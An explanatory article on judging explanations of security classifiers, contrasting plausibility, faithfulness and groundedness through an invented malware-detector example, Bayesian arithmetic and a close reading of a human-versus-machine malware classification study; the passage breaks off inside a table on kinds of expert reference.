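# Checking whether explanations of security classifiers match expert knowledge: plausibility and faithfulness

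## Security classifiers, their explanations, and two ways to judge them

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a security verdict, such as malicious or benign, to a file, an alert, a message or a piece of code. The more accurate models are usually too complicated for a person to see why a particular input got its verdict. Researchers therefore pair the model with an explainer, a method that explains individual verdicts, most often by listing input features with a number beside each. This number, called the feature's attribution, indicates how much the feature influenced the verdict and in which direction.

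Researchers often check such a list by comparing it with what security analysts consider relevant. A good match shows that the explanation looks right to experts, but not that it describes what the model did. An explanation can also describe the model accurately and still look wrong to experts.

### What the classifiers decide, and what happens next

*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning for security, covers ten defensive tasks, including the detection of malware, intrusions, phishing and vulnerable code.

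In malware detection, the input is a program. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes how analysts judge an unfamiliar program from its metadata, the system functions it imports, the text strings inside it, its code and its behavior when run. Classifiers use much of the same evidence. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, can hide a lot of this evidence from both analysts and classifiers.

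Intrusion detection systems analyze network traffic and raise alerts. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a different survey with the same short title, gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. An analyst would expect the explanation of a port-scan alert to list many connections, short durations and few successful logins.

Phishing detectors classify messages as phishing or legitimate. Rules, email filters and domain blacklists did this job before language models came into use, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025). Vulnerability detectors classify source code by whether it contains a flaw, such as a use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. Some of the tools that Nadeem and colleagues survey highlight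 the suspect lines for the developer.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of language models that sort alerts for a security operations center (the team that watches an organization's systems), tells its model that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, perhaps with no further human review, and a "true positive" verdict passes it to an analyst. The analyst then has to decide whether to act, based partly on the explanation. Bhusal and colleagues describe a developer who instead inspects explanations to make sure that a malware classifier relies on relevant features and not on spurious ones. An explanation that points to something true and worrying in the file may help the analyst even if it misdescribes the model, but for the developer such an explanation is useless or harmful.

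### One file, from features to attributions

Take an invented case. A Windows program called invoice_viewer.exe arrives by email. Software reduces it to five yes-or-no features, each coded 1 or 0, and a linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad b = -4$$

A score above zero means malicious. This file scores 3.5.

| Feature | In the file | Weight | Share of training files with it | SHAP attribution | Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline |
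|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linker version 2.25 in the header | yes | 4.0 | 25% | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Packed code | yes | 2.0 | 30% | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| Imports for injecting code into other processes | yes | 1.0 | 10% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Registry path for starting at login | yes | 0.5 | 20% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Valid code signature | no | −2.0 | 40% | +0.8 | 0 |

Real detectors have far more features and are seldom linear. This toy detector is small enough that anyone can see, without an explainer, that it relies mostly on the version number of the linker, the tool that assembled the program. If most of the malicious training files came from one collection, built with the same tools, the version number would be an artifact, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has no real connection to malice.

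Artifacts also turn up in real data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a text classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

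### How explainers compute attributions

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching random subsets of its features off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the resulting scores. Copies close to the original count for more. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

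where $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness, usually with a cap on how many features $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. On the invented file, with "off" meaning 0 and no cap, LIME would recover the four weights 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. It would give the signature nothing, because the file has no signature to switch off. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about the weak point: if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

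SHAP starts from the model's average score and asks how each feature moves it towards the score of this file. The answer depends on the order in which one reveals the features, so SHAP averages over all orders. This average is the Shapley value, a device from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that these values are the only additive attributions with three properties they consider desirable. One is that the attributions account for the whole score:

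$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average score and $\phi_i$ the attribution of feature $i$. For most models the exact calculation is too expensive, and SHAP estimates it from samples. For a linear model with independent features it reduces to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, where $E[x_i]$ is the feature's average in the data. The linker version gets 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.0. The average score here is −3, the five attributions sum to 6.5, and together they make 3.5. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for the linear case gives $b$ as the starting value. In general the sum comes out right only with the average score in its place.)

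Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly, and the obvious method is to multiply it by the feature's value. This fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution, although the feature caused the entire rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

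$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the invented file and an all-zero baseline, the sum is 3.5 − (−4) = 7.5. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images. Malware has no equally natural baseline, since a program with every feature at zero may not resemble any real program.

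The last two columns of the table disagree about the missing signature, but neither contains an error. SHAP compares the file with the average training file, and 40% of training files carry a signature, so its absence counts against this one. Integrated Gradients compares the file with an all-zero file, which has no signature either, so the absence receives no attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explainers to choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. An attribution list is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, the file used for comparison, and an expert who disagrees with the list may be disagreeing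 with the choice of baseline.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Some papers call faithfulness fidelity. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces one for each decision of another model. Its explanations may be very convincing, but nothing in its training ties them to how the other model reaches its decisions.

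Later definitions of plausibility differ slightly. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) includes agreement with domain knowledge. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) asks whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, and treats its usefulness to the reader as a separate property. In security, plausibility depends heavily on the audience, because a list of imported functions that persuades a malware analyst may mean nothing to anyone else. Here, plausibility means how far an explanation agrees with what a knowledgeable person finds convincing or relevant.

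Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

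The invented file shows why it makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. SHAP divides 6.5 points among the five features. An explanation that lists the linker version and the packed code accounts for 4.4 of them, while one that lists the injection functions and the registry path accounts for 1.3. Both explanations are partly right, but setting the linker feature to zero lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the verdict to benign. With the injection and registry features set to zero instead, the score is still 2.0. Researchers can't tell how faithful an explanation is by reading a real model's weights, so they remove or alter features and measure how the score changes.

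### Groundedness

Groundedness, a third property that is easily mistaken for faithfulness, is whether the statements in an explanation are true of the sample examined, whatever the model relied on. An attribution list copied from the input features is grounded almost automatically, but an explanation written by a language model may not be, because it can mention functions that the file does not contain.

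Here are four explanations of the verdict on invoice_viewer.exe. For the linker row only, suppose the feature-extraction software misread the header and the true version is 14.0.

| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| It records keystrokes and sends them to a remote server. | yes | no | no |
| It has linker version 2.25. | no | yes | no |
| Its version field reads 3.1. | no | no | yes |
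| It can inject code into other processes and starts at login. | yes | slightly | yes |

The keystroke explanation describes behavior that would be an excellent reason to block a program, but this program doesn't behave that way and the classifier has no feature for it. The linker statement is false of the file, but the classifier did receive the value 2.25, and that value was the main reason for its verdict. The statement about the version field is true but irrelevant.

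The last row is the worrying case. An analyst would find the explanation convincing, confirm both statements by opening the file, and probably think well of the classifier. But if the attacker rebuilt the same program with a different linker, it would score −0.5 and pass as benign. A harmless program that was unsigned, packed and built with linker 2.25 would score 2.0 and trigger a false alarm.

Working systems also produce explanations that are faithful but not grounded. In Choi's malware system, a language model lists claims about a file, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula turns the list into a score. The claims therefore show exactly how the score was produced, but not how the language model arrived at them. An optional second pass labels each claim as supported, hypothetical or unsupported by the evidence. The formula does not use those labels, so an unsupported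 claim still counts in full.

### Two clashes of wording

"Plausible" has another meaning in work on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that would have received a different verdict, ideally with few changes. *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) uses "plausibility" to mean that the altered input is realistic, i.e. that it follows the distribution of the original data, regardless of expert opinion. For the invented file, "the same program with another linker version" could be plausible in this sense, since such programs surely exist, but an analyst would still find it a baffling reason to call the original malicious.

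"Faithfulness" is a more confusing term, because several security papers use it to mean groundedness. The clearest example is *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026), a malware detector that compares a program's functions with a database of known code and flags the program when a large enough share of them resemble malicious ones. A language model then writes an explanation of a single function. To measure "explanation faithfulness", Karbab split 500 explanations into 2,148 claims and had another language model check each against the machine code of that function and of a similar one from the database. The code supported 91.1% of the claims, which is good evidence that the explanations describe the code correctly. However, the test did not measure how far the verdict depended on the behavior described, because it did not involve altering any programs or rerunning the detector.

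*Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) had people rate faithfulness on a five-point scale alongside accuracy, on the ground that accurate information is critical in this task. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that such ratings cannot measure faithfulness to a model. Other papers check groundedness under different names. *eX-NIDS* (2025) has two experts look for wrong feature values and invented features in written explanations of intrusion verdicts, and calls the results "feature consistency" and "hallucination". *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (2025) uses the word "groundedness" but defines it as the accuracy of responses.

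Work on attribution lists for intrusion detection mostly uses "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the model. Both *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) and *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replace features with baseline values and test whether the change in the model's score follows the attributions. The quickest way to tell which property a paper has measured is to see whether its test compares the explanation with the sample or with the model's behavior.

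## What agreement with experts can show

Suppose analysts mark the features they regard as evidence of malice in each file of a test set, and the features an explainer lists match those marks well. The match could depend on which features the model relies on and whether the explainer reports them accurately, but the comparison does not measure either.

### Four cases

Here, a model is sound if it relies mostly on the evidence that experts consider relevant. Suppose the analysts mark two features of invoice_viewer.exe as relevant, the imports for injecting code and the registry path for starting at login. The toy detector is unsound because it relies mostly on the linker version. A retrained detector that gave most of its weight to the two marked features would be sound. An explanation agrees with the analysts if those two features are at the top of its list.

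| The model relies mostly on | The explanation is | What heads the list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| code injection, registry path | faithful | code injection, registry path | yes |
| code injection, registry path | unfaithful | could be anything | possible by luck |
| linker version, packing | faithful | linker version, packing | no |
| linker version, packing | unfaithful | could be anything, including the analysts' two features | possible |

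So agreement is consistent with a sound model and a faithful explanation, but also with an unsound model and an unfaithful explanation. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, describe the same four combinations of model and explanation for image classifiers. They mark the score of an unfaithful explanation of an unsound model as "uncertain". They expect a low score for an unfaithful explanation of a sound model, which seems slightly too strict, since a bad explainer can still pick out the right features.

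Disagreement with experts is also ambiguous. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, relays the point that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from a poor model or a poor explainer. Wang and Wang blame the model. Their evidence is an experiment with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose weights show exactly how it computes each score. They measured agreement as the share of images in which the pixel with the highest attribution fell inside a box around the digit. Agreement was 100% for the ordinary classifier. They then changed the weight on the top-left pixel to give that pixel the highest attribution for every digit. The change raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but agreement fell to 0%.

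The example is a little contrived. A pixel that raises every digit's score equally doesn't affect the choice between a 7 and a 1, so the explanation is faithful to each score but does little to explain why the model chose a 7. Still, agreement fell sharply while the explanation method stayed as faithful as before. Blaming the model is fair here because the explanation came directly from its weights. With SHAP or LIME on a neural network, the explainer could be at fault instead.

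Even high accuracy does not establish that a model is sound. Wang and Wang took VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, with random weights and no training, and imperceptibly altered the test images to push it towards the right answers. It classified 99.956% of the altered images correctly, compared with 72.230% for the trained network on the original images. Nobody would expect a faithful explanation of the untrained network to pick out the objects in the pictures.

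Some intrusion-detection researchers infer what a model uses from explanations that look right. *UNAD+* (2026), a system for detecting unknown network attacks, applies LIME to one of its classifiers and finds that interpretable traffic attributes keep appearing in the explanations. It takes this to suggest that the classifier is using features relevant to suspicious traffic. It also reports high fidelity for a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier, but that figure applies only to the surrogate, and the LIME explanations would need a separate test. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) goes further and judges the quality of explanations by their agreement with domain knowledge.

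### An explainer that ignores the model

Now take an "explainer" that looks up the analysts' marks for a file and prints them. Write $E(f,x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ on file $x$, and $R(x)$ for the experts' list. An agreement score measures the overlap between $E(f,x)$ and $R(x)$, and this explainer sets

$$E(f,x) = R(x) \quad \text{for every model } f$$

An explanation method that ignores the detector and returns the features experts marked in each file would get a perfect agreement score on every file. The score would still be perfect if a coin toss replaced the detector. No agreement score can be used to detect this problem, because the calculation doesn't involve the detector.

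A method that prints the same list of expert-approved features for every detector will accurately describe a detector that happens to be sound, but the method is still worthless. An explainer is faithful only if its output would have changed had the detector relied on something else.

Some published explainers come close to this hypothetical one. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool, highlights sharp transitions in a picture without using any classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that its output looks strikingly similar to that of some published explainers, and that it can highlight just what seems relevant to the predicted class. A viewer can easily mistake this for an explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two published methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, as essentially edge detectors.

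*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, cites the view that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model rather than the explanation. This is right as a warning, but it overstates what the check can show. If an edge detector replaces the explainer, the check doesn't test the model either, because the detector's output depends only on the input.

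A language model can also write a plausible explanation for a security verdict it was given. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) gives the instructions for producing written analyses of security alerts this way. The model receives the correct classification and has to write as if it were working out the answer from the evidence. Another model then grades the text from 1 to 5, giving a 1 for any sign that the writer knew the answer and a 5 for a systematic analysis that cites specific values. Analysts might well agree with most of the highly graded texts, because they cite real evidence for the right verdict. But if someone presented these texts as explanations of a separate classifier's decisions, nothing in them would depend on that classifier.

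### How much agreement should change one's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows what matters. Let the prior probability be 0.6 that the model is sound and 0.7 that the explainer is faithful, independently of each other. Write $F$ for a faithful explainer and $A$ for agreement with the experts. A faithful explainer agrees with probability 0.9 if the model is sound and 0.1 if it is unsound, so overall

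$$P(A \mid F) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

Let $u$ be the probability that an unfaithful explanation agrees, whatever the model. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.58}{0.7 \times 0.58 + 0.3\,u}$$

| How often unfaithful explanations agree ($u$) | Faithful explainer, after agreement | Faithful explainer, after disagreement | Sound model, after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
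| 20% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 58% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Agreement with experts raises belief in the explainer's faithfulness from 0.7 to 0.87 if unfaithful explanations agree 20% of the time, but lowers it to 0.66 if they agree 70% of the time. Faithful explanations agree 58% of the time. If unfaithful ones agree more often than that, agreement is evidence against faithfulness and disagreement is evidence for it. In the bottom row, every unfaithful explainer behaves like the one that prints the experts' list, so a single disagreement proves that the explainer is faithful.

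In the last column, belief that the model is sound rises from 0.6 in every row, because a faithful explanation of an unsound model is unlikely to agree with experts. The probability that the explainer is faithful and the model unsound drops from 0.28 to about 0.06 or lower. So agreement can be evidence that the model is sound even when it is no evidence that the explainer is faithful, or is evidence that it isn't. The inference about the model requires a decent chance that the explainer is faithful. If the explainer certainly ignores the model, agreement leaves the belief at 0.6.

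An explainer that reproduces the experts' list on one file will probably do so on the next, so agreement on a thousand files is weaker evidence than agreement in a thousand independent tests.

A comparison with experts does not measure $u$, and published studies provide only hints about it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility and faithfulness across several language models, using another language model to judge plausibility against human-written explanations. Models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, although the paper advises caution because the sample was small. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a finding that attributions are both more faithful and closer to human reasons than language models' explanations of themselves are. Both results would fit a fairly low $u$, but neither comes from security,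 and a correlation between averages is weak evidence of how often an individual unfaithful explanation agrees with experts.

Selecting for agreement can also make $u$ high. Explainers often give different lists for the same prediction, so a researcher who tries six and keeps the one that analysts like best has selected for agreement, whether or not that explainer is faithful. Training an explainer on human explanations has the same effect, but stronger. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, partly because an explanation can convince people even when the model is wrong.

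The result also depends on the assumption that a model is sound with probability 0.6. If only one model in five is sound, faithful explanations agree with experts 26% of the time. With $u$ still at 20%, agreement then raises the probability that the explainer is faithful only from 0.7 to 0.75. Using expert agreement to test explainers therefore assumes that classifiers mostly use the same evidence as experts.

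### Do malware classifiers use the analysts' evidence?

The most direct test of this premise is a game described in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023). The 110 players classified the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine benign. Thirty-eight players were experts, most of them working in industry, and 72 were novices, such as students who had taken a course in malware analysis.

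The players worked from reports produced by a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs a program and logs what it does. Every report started blank, and players revealed information by choosing from 15 feature groups. Eight were static, meaning they came from the file itself or from its record on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file. The other seven were dynamic, meaning they came from the program's behavior when run. Each round started at 20 points and lost one for every request that returned any information. Players earned the remaining points only if their verdict was correct, so they had a reason to request only what they expected to help.

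Experts got 16.1 programs right on average and novices 13.7. But both requested about four feature groups per program, and they had the same five favorites: network traffic, antivirus labels, processes, file-system activity and the code signature. The experts seem to have done better because of how they read the evidence. This makes it hard to test whether an explanation matches expert knowledge by comparing feature groups, since novices favored the same ones.

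Aonzo and colleagues then trained two classifiers on 21,944 sandbox reports, half of them from malicious files. One was a random forest, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other was a convolutional neural network. Neither used the two VirusTotal groups, which had helped label the training files, so 13 groups remained. In cross-validation, both reached an AUC of about 0.995, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. On the game's programs, with all 13 groups available, the forest classified 17 of the 20 correctly and the network 16.

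To rank the feature groups for the models, the researchers used SHAP. For the experts, they counted how often players had opened each group.

| Feature group | Type | Forest | Network | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | dynamic | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Processes | dynamic | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| File system | dynamic | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Signature | static | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Registry | dynamic | 11 | 10 | 5 |
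| Services | dynamic | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Imports | static | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Strings | static | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Header metadata | static | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate) | dynamic | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Libraries loaded at runtime | dynamic | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Sections | static | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Resources | static | 1 | 1 | 13 |

Resources, the part of a program that holds embedded data such as icons and menus, ranked first for both models and last for the experts. Processes ranked second for the experts and last for both models.

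Spearman's rank correlation condenses each pair of columns into one number, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of group $i$, and $n = 13$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences sum to 490 for the forest and the experts, which gives a correlation of about −0.35. They sum to 516 for the neural network and the experts (a correlation of about −0.42) and to 102 for the two models (about 0.72).

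With only 13 groups, the two negative correlations are compatible with chance (p is about 0.25 and 0.16), so they don't establish that the models reverse the experts' order. Resources alone account for a good part of the negative correlations. Without them, the correlations with the experts are about −0.17 and −0.26. The two models are quite different, but their orders largely agree, and neither shows any sign of matching the experts' order.

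Aonzo and colleagues stress that the models rely more on static features and the experts on dynamic ones. The models' tendency is mild, since four of the six static groups are in each model's top seven and a random order would put about three there. The models and experts disagree much more strikingly over particular groups, above all resources and processes.

### Why a faithful explanation would look wrong

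If SHAP ranked the groups correctly, a faithful list of the forest's top five would contain resources, services, header metadata, network traffic and the signature. Two of these are in the experts' top five. The neural network's faithful list would share only network traffic with the experts' list. Five groups drawn at random would share 1.9 on average, so the forest's list matches the experts' about as well as a random one does, and the neural network's list matches it less well. The "explainer" that prints the experts' list would get five out of five for both models.

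These rankings are averages over many files, so an explanation of a single file might match the experts better or worse. But anyone who chose an explainer by its average agreement with these experts would probably reject the faithful one.

A model can also look wrong to experts and still be right about malware. Aonzo and colleagues inspected their reports by hand and found that malicious programs tend to hide executables or large blocks of raw data among their resources. One program in the game, a dropper (malware that installs other malware), did this, but 96% of the experts who classified it correctly had never opened the resources, because they had enough evidence from elsewhere. In the slides for their conference talk, Aonzo and colleagues advise analysts to always look at the resources. So a model that doesn't use the experts' evidence may have learned something silly, or something real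 that experts seldom need.

### The replay, and the limits of the game

The models had data from all 13 groups for every program, while the humans had seen about four. To reduce this difference, Aonzo and colleagues retrained both models on the experts' five favorite groups, excluding the VirusTotal ones, and replayed rounds from the five best expert players, giving the models only what the expert had opened. The forest classified 4 of 8 programs correctly and the neural network 3, while the experts had classified all 8 correctly. With seven groups, each model classified 5 of 13 programs correctly, and the experts all 13.

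The models' results can't be distinguished from random guessing, though Aonzo and colleagues call them worse. A score of 4 out of 8 is exactly what guessing would be expected to give, and the other scores are too close to half, on too few programs, to show a difference. The experts' perfect record is also partly due to the selection of the five best players.

The replay does not rule out that models can use the experts' evidence, because the same cut-down models had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 in cross-validation on the full set of reports. They failed in the game because most of their inputs were blank. An expert often decided after opening three groups or fewer, and the researchers filled each gap in the model's input with the most common value for that feature. The model therefore classified a program that was partly made up, whereas a human reasons without the groups they skip.

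Missing values may also explain the models' ranking. At least one dynamic feature was missing in 83% of the reports, while static features were rarely missing, so the dynamic ones were less dependable during training. Other work suggests that models learn more easily from static features. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) found that models with only static features beat models with only dynamic ones, and that combining the two brought little or no improvement. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) adds that a sandbox with limited time often can't observe everything a program would do, and that its reports are difficult to turn into fixed features.

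The experts' column also has weaknesses. A player can open a group without giving it weight. Players often tried to open the antivirus labels, which existed for only four of the 20 programs, and a player who opened the network traffic may have found nothing of interest there. The price of each purchase discouraged players from checking groups that are only occasionally informative, and the catalog always appeared in the same order.

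The groups are also so broad that humans and models can agree on one for different reasons. Both rank network traffic highly, for example, but they get different evidence from it. One malicious program contacted the address phone2347.ddns[.]net. A person can see that this belongs to a dynamic DNS service, which lets an address point to a changing set of machines, and that it is an odd address for a program unrelated to phones to contact. The models had a score for how random the letters looked, and this name did not look random enough.

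The models' column depends on SHAP, so the best test of whether models use experts' evidence relies on an explainer that may not be faithful to these models. The two models' agreement is only partly reassuring, because they shared the training data and the explainer. Features that carry overlapping information are a particular worry. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) removed features that correlated at 0.95 or more with another feature and sometimes found a different set of top features. In the game, imports and libraries loaded at runtime probably overlap in this way, and SHAP may have divided the credit between them differently than another method would.

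### Evidence since the game

No one appears to have repeated the game with new players or newer models. The nearest recent test, *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026), starts from the models. Mohammed and Zhang trained a neural network on six mixtures of packed and unpacked files, with five runs for each mixture. They found the most important features with TRUSTEE, which builds a small decision tree to imitate a classifier. They then located those features in the files' bytes and worked with security experts to interpret them. By their count, 85–90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behavior.

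When all the benign files were unpacked and all the malicious ones packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text string "QQSV", whose letters are the bytes of four consecutive machine instructions that a common compiler produces. The string occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, where packing had mostly obscured it. Once the mixture included packed benign files, fragments of signing certificates became the most important features. A second kind of classifier, XGBoost, showed the same pattern.

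This supports the conclusion from the game, but the 85–90% figure is less reliable than it looks. None of the mixtures contained unpacked malware. Mohammed and Zhang also count certificate fragments as unrelated to behavior, whereas the experts in the game ranked the signature fourth out of 13. An analyst wants to know who signed the program and whether the signature is valid, and a classifier that detects a few certificate bytes has a crude version of that information. Whether this counts as using the experts' evidence depends on the definition, and a looser definition would lower the figure a lot.

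Mohammed and Zhang repeated the analysis on EMBER, a public malware dataset with a standard set of features. In two runs, a single feature received an importance of 1.0, which means that the tree TRUSTEE built to imitate the classifier used only that feature. Such a tree may be a poor copy of a model with 500 trees, so the result may reflect TRUSTEE more than the classifier.

Whether a phishing detector is sound can also depend on its training data. *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* (2024) compared SHAP values across datasets and found that the same feature could count towards phishing in one dataset and against it in another. Soundness therefore has to be established for each trained model.

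Sometimes a classifier does not receive the evidence that experts use. Analysts write YARA rules, which are short patterns that identify a malware family or a capability. *Living off the Analyst* (2024) extracted useful features from such rules, and these features differ from those in EMBER. A classifier without these features cannot rely on them, so a faithful explanation cannot mention them, even if analysts consider them important.

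Classifiers built on language models might behave more like people, though not always in good ways. The antivirus company G DATA (2026) reports on its blog that language models often misjudge the importance of their findings and rely heavily on VirusTotal results when these are available. In the game, antivirus labels were among the groups that human players opened most.

### What expert agreement is good for

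Agreement with experts is still useful when an explanation is meant to help an analyst handle an alert, because familiar terms are quicker to understand. Aonzo and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional analysts often classified a sample in less than 30 seconds, which is too little time to work out what "QQSV" means. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also treats plausibility as making explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) goes further and suggests that, for some uses, it can be desirable for explanations to resemble human reasons even when they do not quite match what the network did.

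*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that several explanations may be valid for an ambiguous case, so an explanation that disagrees with one analyst's list could still be useful to another analyst.

A useful explanation can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the real reasoning behind it. They think this may be the worst outcome.

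Agreement is most informative in an audit, where someone wants to know whether a model is sound and already has good reason to trust the explainer. Wang and Wang see the purpose of an explanation as finding mismatches between a model and prior knowledge, because mismatches show developers what to repair. In the example with invented numbers, if the explainer is certainly faithful, agreement raises the probability that the model is sound from 0.6 to 0.93, and disagreement lowers it to 0.14. These probabilities no longer depend on how often unfaithful explanations agree with experts.

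Sun calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, since every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes criteria that favor opposite explanations of the same model output, so a report that an explainer passed a faithfulness test means little unless it names the test. Even an imperfect test helps. Suppose it raises the probability that the explainer is faithful from 0.7 to 0.95, and unfaithful explanations still agree with experts 70% of the time. The probability that the model is sound is then 0.91 after agreement, compared with 0.82 without the test, and 0.16 after disagreement, compared with 0.25.

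## Collecting expert knowledge to compare against

An expert reference records the features, lines of code, behaviors or reasons that experts consider relevant to a verdict. The invoice_viewer.exe example uses an invented analyst, so nobody had to collect its reference. In practice, researchers have to decide which experts to ask, what to show them and how to combine their answers. They make these decisions before running an explainer, and each one can change the agreement score.

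### Four kinds of expert reference

The expert knowledge that is easiest to collect is a single list of features for the whole task. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) used a list called FeatureSmith as expert knowledge about Android malware, and warned that it might be outdated. A single list also doesn't account for differences between samples. Spyware and ransomware do different things, so a sensible explanation of a spyware sample will leave out features that are on the list because of ransomware.

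Having experts mark each sample avoids this problem. For source code, experts mark the vulnerable lines, and for malware they would mark the relevant features of each file. Fan and colleagues describe this work as slow, error-prone and hard even for experts. One dataset they used covers 71 malware families, and its creators analyzed only three programs per family by hand. That is about 213 programs, while Fan and colleagues used 4,741 from that dataset.

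Security companies also publish technical reports on malware, which describe what a program does but seldom mention a classifier's features.

The fourth kind comes from public frameworks. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalog of attackers' techniques, grouped by the goal they serve, and D3FEND is a companion catalog of defensive techniques. *ISADM* (2025) explains how D3FEND connects the two. A "may-detect" link runs from a defensive technique, such as analyzing an email, to an attack technique it could reveal, such as a malicious attachment. Someone still has to translate the techniques into features before comparing them with a classifier's explanations.

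| Expert reference | Cost | Level of detail | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature list per task | low, paid once | same features for every sample | outdated, or wrong for some kinds of attack |
| Marks on each sample | high, paid for every sample | features or lines in that sample | slips, and differences between experts |
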